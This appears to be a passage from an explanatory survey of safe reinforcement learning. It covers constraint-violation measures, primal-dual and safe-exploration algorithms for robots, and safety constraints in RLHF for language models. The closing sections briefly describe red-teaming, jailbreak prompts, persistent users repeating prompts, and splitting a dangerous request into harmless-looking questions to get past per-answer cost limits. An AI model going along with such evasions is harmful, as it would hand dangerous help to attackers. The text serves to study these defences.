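Distributionally robust methods reduce this dependence by requiring a chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a set. Wachi and colleagues list one such method, published by Kordabad and colleagues in 2022. On the example road, a designer could require a failure probability of at most 1 per cent for every gust frequency up to 20 per cent. This would rule out the start at 4.5 but still allow starts well beyond 4. But if gusts are independent in every distribution in the set, the requirement does not protect against trips that are windy throughout.

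## Violations while the policy is being learned

A limit on expected cost or failure probability applies to one policy at a time. During training, an agent runs hundreds or thousands of policies, and if it learns on a real machine, every policy's violations matter.

### Counting violations across episodes

Suppose training lasts K episodes and the agent runs policy π_k in episode k. With a cost limit of d, the simplest measure of *cumulative violation* is

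the sum over all episodes of J_C(π_k) − d,

where J_C(π_k) is the policy's expected cost. *Regret* is the corresponding sum for reward. It adds up how far each policy's expected return falls short of the best policy that meets the limit. Theorists try to prove that both sums grow more slowly than K, so that the averages per episode shrink towards zero.

This measure lets a cautious episode cancel an unsafe one. Suppose the limit is 25 and the policies have expected costs of 30 and 20 in turn. The differences are +5 and −5, so the sum is zero after every second episode, although half of the policies exceed the limit. The *strong* cumulative violation counts only the excesses:

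the sum over all episodes of the larger of 0 and J_C(π_k) − d.

Over 1,000 episodes, the 500 unsafe policies contribute 5 each, for a total of 2,500.

Claims of "zero violation" can also depend on cancellation. If the limit is 25, the first 100 policies each have a cost of 45, and the next 900 each have a cost of 22, the violations sum to 2,000 − 2,700 = −700. The algorithm has no net violation, even though its first 100 policies were all far over the limit.

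The strong version still measures expected costs. Policy B from the earlier example, which is unsafe throughout one episode in 40, meets the limit of 25 exactly, so it adds nothing to the total even in its worst episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) goes further by adding up how far the mean cost exceeds the limit at each step, so a low mean cost at one step cannot offset a high one at another step in the same episode.

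### From cancelling to strong bounds

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta drew attention to the problem in 2020, when they analysed several algorithms for unknown CMDPs. These included *primal-dual* algorithms, which alternate between updating the policy and updating the Lagrange multiplier λ. For the primal-dual algorithms, they could bound only the cancelling sums, and they left open whether such an algorithm could keep the strong sums small.

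Violations recur during training because the cost oscillates around its limit. While the cost is above the limit, λ rises until the policy changes enough to bring the cost down. By then λ is higher than necessary, so the cost falls well below the limit, λ drops, and the cost eventually exceeds the limit again. The average over all the policies converges to the solution, but the individual policies keep oscillating around it.

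Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved a strong bound that grows like √K, but their algorithm needs much more computation. The first efficient primal-dual algorithm with a strong bound came from Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. It rewards the policy for randomness and changes the update of the multiplier to

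λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C(π_k) − d), kept between 0 and a fixed maximum,

where η is the step size and τ a small positive number. Because λ shrinks a little at every update, the swings die down. The same terms move the solution slightly away from the best policy, so τ has to be small, which slows convergence.

The experiment used a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The older algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. Changing its learning rate changed how often it oscillated but not how far. It still looked better than the new algorithm by the cancelling measure, but worse by the strong measure. The new algorithm used step sizes chosen by experiment, because with the values from the theorem any benefit took many episodes to appear.

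Later work improved the bounds. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) compares its algorithm, FlexDOME, with earlier ones. The table gives the strong bounds without constants and logarithms. The fourth column, derived from the second, shows how many times longer training must last to halve the bound on the average violation per episode.

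| Work | Violation | Regret | Longer training to halve average violation | Covers the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | √K | 4 times | no |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | about 16,000 times | yes |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | 128 times | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2025; Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | √K | √K | 4 times | no |
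| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | constant | K^(5/6) | 2 times | yes |

The 2023 algorithm also needs to know a strictly safe policy in advance, while the others only need one to exist. The exponent 0.93 is 13/14 rounded, so halving the bound on average violation takes 2^14, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. A bound that shrinks this slowly is hardly informative for a run of realistic length, but it does prove that the algorithm cannot keep violating the constraint by a fixed amount in a fixed share of episodes.

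A strong bound also caps the number of bad episodes. If the total excess is at most V, at most V/ε policies can exceed the limit by ε or more. In the alternating example, V is 2,500, so at most 500 policies can exceed the limit by 5, and 500 do. The sum that allows cancellation is zero in this example and gives no such cap.

The last column of the table matters when training ends. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that strong regret that grows slowly supports a guarantee for a *mixture* of all the policies, but not directly for the last one. To use the mixture, the operator draws one of the K training policies at random before each episode. In the alternating example, the mixture has an expected cost of 25 and meets the limit, while the last policy may have an expected cost of 30.

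### A safety margin that shrinks

FlexDOME trains the agent against a stricter limit than the real one. The difference is a safety margin that shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/6), where k is the number of the episode. Zuo and colleagues show that, after an initial phase, the violation in episode k is at most

the larger of 0 and (learning error in episode k − margin in episode k).

The margin is chosen to shrink no faster than the learning error. Once the margin is larger than the error, the violation is zero, and the total violation stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. The agent earns less reward because it aims below the real limit throughout. The sum of the margins grows like K^(5/6), and so does the bound on regret.

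The constant can be large because it covers a long initial phase. During this phase, the margin may be so large that no policy can satisfy the stricter limit, so the proof assumes the greatest possible violation in every episode. The length of the phase grows at least as fast as the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. For the five-step episodes in the experiments, that factor alone is about 2 million.

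In those experiments, on random problems with 20 states and five actions, FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while two other primal-dual algorithms oscillated and accumulated more violations. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the better of the two. Zuo and colleagues had multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious, so the results support the idea of a shrinking margin but do not test the margin for which the theorem holds.

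*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) extends strong bounds to a harder setting, where the problem can change from one episode to the next. It first bounds the cancelling sum, then modifies how the algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier to bound the strong sum.

### Staying within the expected limit throughout

A stricter goal is to keep the expected cost of every policy the agent runs within the limit, from the first episode on. DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), which Bura and colleagues published in 2022, achieves this for problems with finitely many states. It assumes the best plausible case for reward, which encourages the agent to try new behaviour, and the worst plausible case for cost. It starts with a policy that the designer knows to be safe and keeps using it until the data are good enough to certify other policies as safe.

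Suppose the cost limit is 25, the known policy has a cost of 15, and a new policy has an estimated cost of 18, give or take 10. In the worst case the new policy's cost is 28, so the agent isn't allowed to use it. With about four times as much data, the uncertainty falls to 5 and the worst case to 23, so the agent is allowed to switch.

To collect this data, the agent uses the *slack*, the gap of 10 between the known policy's cost and the limit. It can run the known policy most of the time and an unknown one with probability p. If episodes have 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, the unknown policy costs at most 1,000. The mixture meets the limit if

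15 + p(1,000 − 15) ≤ 25,

which allows p to be about 1 per cent. A known policy with a cost of exactly 25 would leave no room for experiments. The example also shows how weak the promise is for a single episode. The agent may try something completely unknown about once in 100 episodes, and each trial may be unsafe from start to finish.

Guaranteeing that no violations occur during learning requires some prior knowledge of this kind. Suppose an episode consists of one choice between two buttons, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 100, and the agent does not know which is which. If it presses the first button with probability q, its expected cost is 100q in one case and 100(1 − q) in the other. The larger of these is at least 50, so if the limit is 25, every first policy violates the constraint in at least one of the two cases. Müller and colleagues (2024) make the same point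 in general terms and conclude that, without further assumptions, an algorithm can guarantee safety only in most episodes.

Without a known safe policy, an algorithm can try to confine violations to the start of training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm whose policies may exceed the limit during an initial estimation phase. With high probability, every policy it runs after this phase and the policy it returns are safe, so the total violation does not grow with the length of training. The bound on the phase's length contains the fourth power of the number of steps per episode, so doubling the episode length can make the phase 16 times as long.

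A designer who can tolerate small violations can relax the limit instead of tightening it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses both versions of an algorithm that plans with a limit slightly above the real one if small violations are acceptable, and slightly below it if they are not.

### Confidence in the guarantee and risk in each episode

DOPE and similar methods handle only finitely many states. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to robots with continuous states and actions. The designer supplies a rough model of the dynamics and a bound B on its error, much as in the stability method of Berkenkamp and colleagues. The algorithm, SBSRL, then works as follows:

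1. It draws M random models from a Gaussian process centred on the rough model.
2. Before each episode, it adjusts these models to stay within the range that the data so far allow.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is below the limit, by a fixed margin, under every one of the M models.
4. The policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain enough for the agent to learn something. When no policy within the cost limit does so any more, exploration ends.

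If M is large enough, at least one of the models is probably very close to the real system, and the margin covers the remaining difference. The designer must also know enough at the start that at least one policy is safe, with some slack, under all plausible models.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy during training and the final policy have an expected cost of at most d on the real system. One δ covers the chance that the Gaussian process fitted to the data is misleading, and the other covers the chance that none of the M models is close enough.

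This guarantee involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The first is the confidence level, which is 95 per cent when δ = 0.025 and covers the whole training run. If 100 teams each trained a robot this way, on average at most five would ever run a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit. The second is the chance of a disaster in a single episode, which is included in the expected cost. The theorem would still hold if every policy in the other 95 runs behaved like policy B, with disasters in about 25 of every 1,000 training episodes.

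Raising the confidence level to 99.9 per cent would make the expected cost less likely to exceed the limit, but it would not prevent any of these 25 episodes. To make single episodes safer, the designer has to change the constraint, for example to a joint chance constraint. The paper names constraints on individual states as future work.

The required number of models can be very large. With four state variables and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 8,900 models when B = 2 and about 200 million when B = 3. Both figures leave out a term that grows as the required accuracy increases. The researchers acknowledge that this bound is conservative and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

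In simulation, SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five seeds each, and met the cost constraint in every training episode. A version that ignored the spread between the models and applied the constraint only to the average model violated it on both tasks.

The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. The starting policy came from a dataset of real drives. The car improved on this policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout, while the average-model version had higher costs. The theorem does not cover this experiment because it used an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process.

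### Filtering policy updates on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use neither a model of the dynamics nor a set of plausible ones. Their method, RSGF-RL, filters changes to the policy, whereas a safety filter changes single actions. At each update, PPO proposes a change to the policy's parameters, and the method selects the closest change ξ that satisfies

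αv + g·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0.

Here v is the estimated excess over the limit (negative if the policy is safe), g is the direction in which the excess grows fastest, and α and β are positive constants. A policy is allowed to become somewhat riskier if it is well below the limit, but not if it is at the limit. The last term is included because g describes only the effect of small changes.

With exact values of v and g and small enough steps, a safe policy would stay safe at every update. In practice the algorithm estimates them from recorded runs. With high probability, a policy that starts out safe then never exceeds the limit by more than

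b + ε + (b′ + ε)²/(2α(β − Lh)),

where b is the bias in the estimate of v, b′ the bias in the estimate of g, ε the sampling error, h the largest step size and L a limit on how fast g can change. More runs reduce ε but not the biases. If the initial policy is unsafe, its excess shrinks towards this level by a factor of 1 − αh per update. The probability that the bound fails grows in proportion to the number of updates.

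Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among moving obstacles. All training took place in simulation, with 520 to 790 million steps per task and five seeds. The robots then used the finished policies without further training.

The humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground while squatting, and its base and head below 0.2 metres while crawling. RSGF-RL learned both movements within these limits. On the walking task, it had substantially fewer violations than plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. Both methods used the same walking reward, which already favoured an upright posture and a steady base height. For squatting and crawling, plain PPO's reward had no term for the height limits, so PPO is a weak baseline on those two tasks.

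The squatting experiments also included stronger baselines. RSGF-RL was safer than constrained policy optimisation and earned more reward, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with similar reward. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but the right penalty varied from task to task. In the drone experiments, PPO did include safety penalties. RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training at a comparable return, and on the real drone its policy avoided approaching obstacles.

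The theoretical bound explains little of this success. On the humanoid tasks α was 0.00002, so the bound's last term multiplies the squared error in g by at least 25,000. With an error of 0.01, the bound allows policies to exceed the constraint by 2.5 discounted unsafe steps per episode, although the constraint permits only about 0.02. If the initial policy is unsafe, the bound guarantees only that the squatting task's roughly 6,000 updates will remove about 6 per cent of the initial excess.

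The required number of runs is also impractically large. Reducing the sampling error in v to one discounted unsafe step, with 94 per cent confidence over 6,000 updates, would take about 250,000 episodes per update. The experiment used 4,096 segments, each lasting 24 steps, or about half a second. The cost estimate is biased partly because it ignores everything that happens after a segment ends. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of the theorem's conditions and that they have no tight bounds on the biases.

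The paper's title refers to probabilistic safety, and its theory covers joint chance constraints. In the experiments, such a constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse. The researchers therefore limited the discounted number of unsafe steps and used that limit to bound the probability of a violation. Without discounting, the limit would keep this probability below the target of 10 per cent on the humanoid tasks. At the discount factor they used, 0.99, their formula gives an upper bound of about 300 per cent for a 500-step episode, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

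### Limiting the chance of failure during exploration

Some methods estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly and use it to restrict what the agent tries. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj et al., 2021), the agent trains a second critic, alongside the usual critic for reward, to estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. During exploration, the agent rejects actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold and draws new ones.

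An ordinary critic can badly misjudge the risk of actions that are rare in the data, and an underestimate would allow a dangerous action. The training loss therefore raises the risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. An unfamiliar action then looks riskier than it probably is until the agent has evidence that it is safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use this overestimate to bound the probability of failure, with high confidence, at every training iteration.

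In use, the critic resembles a safety filter, but it needs no model or safe set. It must instead learn from examples of failure, so some failures have to occur first, either during training or while earlier data was being collected, unless the designer can supply them from a simulator. The method is better suited to a robot that can fall a few times without lasting damage than to one that would be destroyed by its first fall.

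A bound on failure at each iteration also differs from a bound for the whole of training. In the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, one confidence level covers all the experiments jointly, so under the theorem's assumptions the probability that the pendulum ever falls during learning is at most δ. If each policy may fail in 1 per cent of its episodes, 1,000 training episodes can contain ten failures on average. By the union bound, a risk of 0.001 per cent per episode would keep the chance of any failure in those 1,000 episodes to at most 1 per cent. Confirming so low a rate by testing alone, at the 95 per cent confidence level, would take about 300,000 episodes of a fixed policy without a failure.

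## The same choice in training language models

Developers of language models also have to choose between ruling out every violation and limiting how often violations occur on average. Here the model is the policy, and the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A violation is a harmful answer, such as working instructions for making a poison gas.

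### Harmlessness as an expected cost

The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. A single score works poorly when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the request better than a refusal but is more harmful.

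Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train separate models for the two aims. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and rank answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. A *cost model* C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful answers get positive costs and safe answers negative ones. It treats

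1/(1 + e^(−C))

as the probability that an answer is harmful. A cost of 0 means an even chance, and a cost of 5 means about 99 per cent.

Dai and colleagues first write down the strict goal, which is to maximise the expected reward subject to C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the model might give. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replace it with a limit on the average over prompts and answers:

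E[C] ≤ −d,

where d is a margin that the designer chooses. A Lagrange multiplier balances reward against cost, as in other problems with an expected-cost limit.

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers from the current model, a practice called *red-teaming*, and added these to the training set. On evaluation prompts that included some from red-teaming, crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. In a separate comparison, none of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

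Later papers vary the scheme. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that handle images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Safe answers have negative costs, so they can cancel out harmful ones in the average. The same problem arose on the example road, where nine steps in the middle outweighed one step far off the edge. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *safety compensation*. In the paper's example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though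 its second answer is harmful.

If the model became more cautious on the first prompt, it could incur an even higher cost on the second and stay within the limit. If the first cost fell to −16, the second could rise to 15 and the average would still be below zero. The multiplier also falls whenever the average is below the limit, which weakens the pressure to correct the harmful answer.

Peng and colleagues found the same effect in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below zero even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the expected-cost limit did not make it safer.

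Their alternative, *rectified policy optimisation* (RePO), replaces C with the larger of C and 0. A safe answer then adds nothing to the average, however cautious it is, so the average is zero only if no answer is harmful. The algorithm trains the model for helpfulness alone on safe answers, but subtracts a weighted cost on harmful ones. The weight rises for as long as harmful answers occur.

Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the strict one if the penalty weight can grow without limit. In practice, they cap the weight to keep training under control. The model can then still learn to give a harmful answer if the reward outweighs the penalty.

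The table shows their results for two models. The cost model and GPT-4 judged largely different sets of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
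| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Both models trained with Safe RLHF had average costs far below zero, yet the cost model classed about 9 and 23 per cent of their answers, respectively, as unsafe. RePO did better according to both the cost model and GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings are the more independent evidence, because RePO was trained against the same cost model. GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

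RePO still works with an average, so like other expected-cost methods it does not single out rare, severe harm.

### Limits on the costliest answers

Work from 2026 addresses severity by looking at the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model with a reference model, which is the same model before reinforcement learning. Let Q_new(q) be the cost that a share q of the trained model's answers does not exceed, and Q_ref(q) the same for the reference model. Their method, RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance), requires

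the integral over q from 0 to 1 of w(q) × (the larger of 0 and Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) ≥ κ.

The designer chooses the weights w. Equal weights treat all parts of the distribution alike, while CVaR weights count only the costliest answers.

Ideally, the trained model would have a lower cost than the reference model at every q, a condition called *stochastic dominance*. The formula doesn't ensure this, because it adds up the improvements and leaves out any deterioration. Suppose every answer of the reference model has a cost of 0, while the trained model's costs are −20 for 90 per cent of its answers and 50 for the rest. With equal weights the integral is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments, although a tenth of the answers have become much worse. With CVaR weights on the costliest tenth, the integral is zero, so the model doesn't meet the constraint.

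The paper's theorem guarantees that the weighted risk falls by at least κ if the trained model is no worse than the reference at any q. The researchers expect any deterioration to shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint does not enforce this.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, with seven sets of weights and three seeds for each. According to the cost model, 97 per cent of answers were safe with CVaR weights, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF, 92 per cent for equal weights and 55 per cent for the reference model. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst answers, so the choice of constraint changed which kind of harm the model reduced. The CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model, though some other weightings improved safety without reducing helpfulness.

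The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6 per cent of prompts and more harmful on 24.9 per cent, with ties on the rest. That gap is smaller than the variation between seeds.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to the reward to improve the answers with the lowest rewards. This reduces harm only to the extent that the reward model gives harmful answers low scores.

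### Testing the average on new prompts

Safe RLHF estimates the expected cost from samples, so the true value may be above the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test to the end of training. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. It sets some prompts aside before training.
2. It trains the model against a stricter limit, adding a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.
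3. It measures the trained model's costs on the m prompts it set aside and computes an upper confidence bound, the average cost + t × s/√m. Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the confidence level.
4. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can keep the old model.

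The probability that the method returns a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples but can be poor if a few very rare answers have enormous costs.

As with SBSRL, the confidence level applies to the average cost and not to individual answers. Suppose half of a model's answers have a cost of −10.5 and the other half a cost of 9.5. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is about −0.3, so the model passes even though half of its answers are harmful.

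In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, this would be just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, but they all used resampled versions of the same data. Every model passed the test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

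### A safety budget for each answer

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee for each answer. Its system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and controls how it generates text. InferenceGuard uses the running budget of Sauté RL, which requires nonnegative costs. Once the budget runs out, the answer incurs an infinite penalty.

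If an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty exists, then by the theorem it keeps every answer within the budget with probability one, because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite.

The practical system can only approximate this policy. It generates several continuations, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. A small critic network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget. If the critic predicts that it won't, the system gives that continuation a large but finite penalty.

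With a budget of 10, 91.04 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers stayed within the budget, as did all answers from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. The Alpaca-7B result shows how far the search can fall short of the theorem. If none of the sampled continuations is safe, the system, unlike the safety filters for robots, has no certified action to fall back on. A fixed refusal could serve as the fallback if the cost model scored it as safe, but it would not help the user.

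### Errors in the learned cost

For a language model, the constraint itself is an estimate, whereas anyone can check whether the vehicle on the example road is between −5 and 5. In tests by Dai and colleagues, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched the crowdworkers' safety labels 85.83 per cent of the time and their harmlessness rankings 70.44 per cent of the time. Pairs of crowdworkers agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time, so even a model that perfectly copied one person's judgements would not match everyone's.

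A model can therefore satisfy the learned constraint on every answer and still cause harm. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful and the cost model misclassifies 14 per cent of the harmful answers and 14 per cent of the safe ones. If the developer discards every answer with a positive predicted cost, all the remaining answers satisfy the constraint, but 14 per cent of them are harmful.

Training can increase this share because it also reinforces harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Peng and colleagues had to carefully tune their algorithm's settings to stop models from producing meaningless text that scored well.

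Another problem with HC-RLHF is that its threshold, a cost of zero, need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Its cost model learns only from comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. The training loss depends on the difference between two costs, so costs that were all 5 higher would fit the comparisons equally well. The held-out test cannot detect such a shift because it uses the same cost model.

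Human labels on new answers measure harm more directly than cost models do, so the fall from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent is stronger evidence than the percentages from cost models. However, people can label only a small share of the answers that a widely used model produces.

### Rare failures in a large number of answers

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. A test of 3,000 answers without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent. At a billion answers a day, that rate would produce about a million failures daily, and a rate of one in a million would still produce about 1,000.

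Jones and colleagues estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives much more information than recording only whether each answer was harmful. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may have a p of 0.01 per cent. Over many prompts these small risks add up, as they do over the steps of an episode, so at least one failure can be likely even if p is low for every prompt.

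The most dangerous prompts in a large deployment may not appear in a small test, so the method extrapolates. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) often falls by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimate this factor from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

For example, suppose −ln Q(n) is 16 for n = 100 and 8 for n = 1,000. The riskiest prompt in 1,000 then has an elicitation probability of about 0.03 per cent, so a small test would probably miss the behaviour. If −ln Q(n) keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, it falls to 4 at n = 10,000 and 2 at n = 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 1.8 and 13.5 per cent.

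The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quicker to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 prompts using only 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk of the worst prompt 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

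These forecasts are useful, but they do not put an upper bound on the risk. The deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and forecasting for a billion prompts would require extrapolating much further. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in deployment and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

### The missing set of permitted prompts

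Robust constraint satisfaction needs a stated set of disturbances. In language models, the uncertainty comes from what users write and from the model's random choice of tokens. There is no equivalent of the wind on the road, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text.

A designer could allow every possible prompt and require a harmless response to each. A model that always gave the same harmless refusal would meet this standard, but it would be useless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a proof for a useful model would have to cover about 10^450 prompts of 100 tokens alone. Berkenkamp and colleagues could check a grid of pendulum states because nearby states behave alike. This isn't assured for prompts, since changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

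Allowing only ordinary, well-meant prompts would make the problem easier, but the developer cannot define these prompts precisely or make users stick to them. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts in deployment follow the same distribution as those in training. Its developers warn that the guarantee can weaken if users rephrase requests to avoid detection. Ji and colleagues leave *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

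Attackers can also repeat a prompt until it works, so a low average rate over all users gives little protection against one persistent user.

Safe RLHF also treats each prompt and answer separately. In a conversation, a user can split a dangerous request into several questions that each look harmless. Every answer may then satisfy the cost limit, even if the answers together provide instructions the model would have refused to give all at once.
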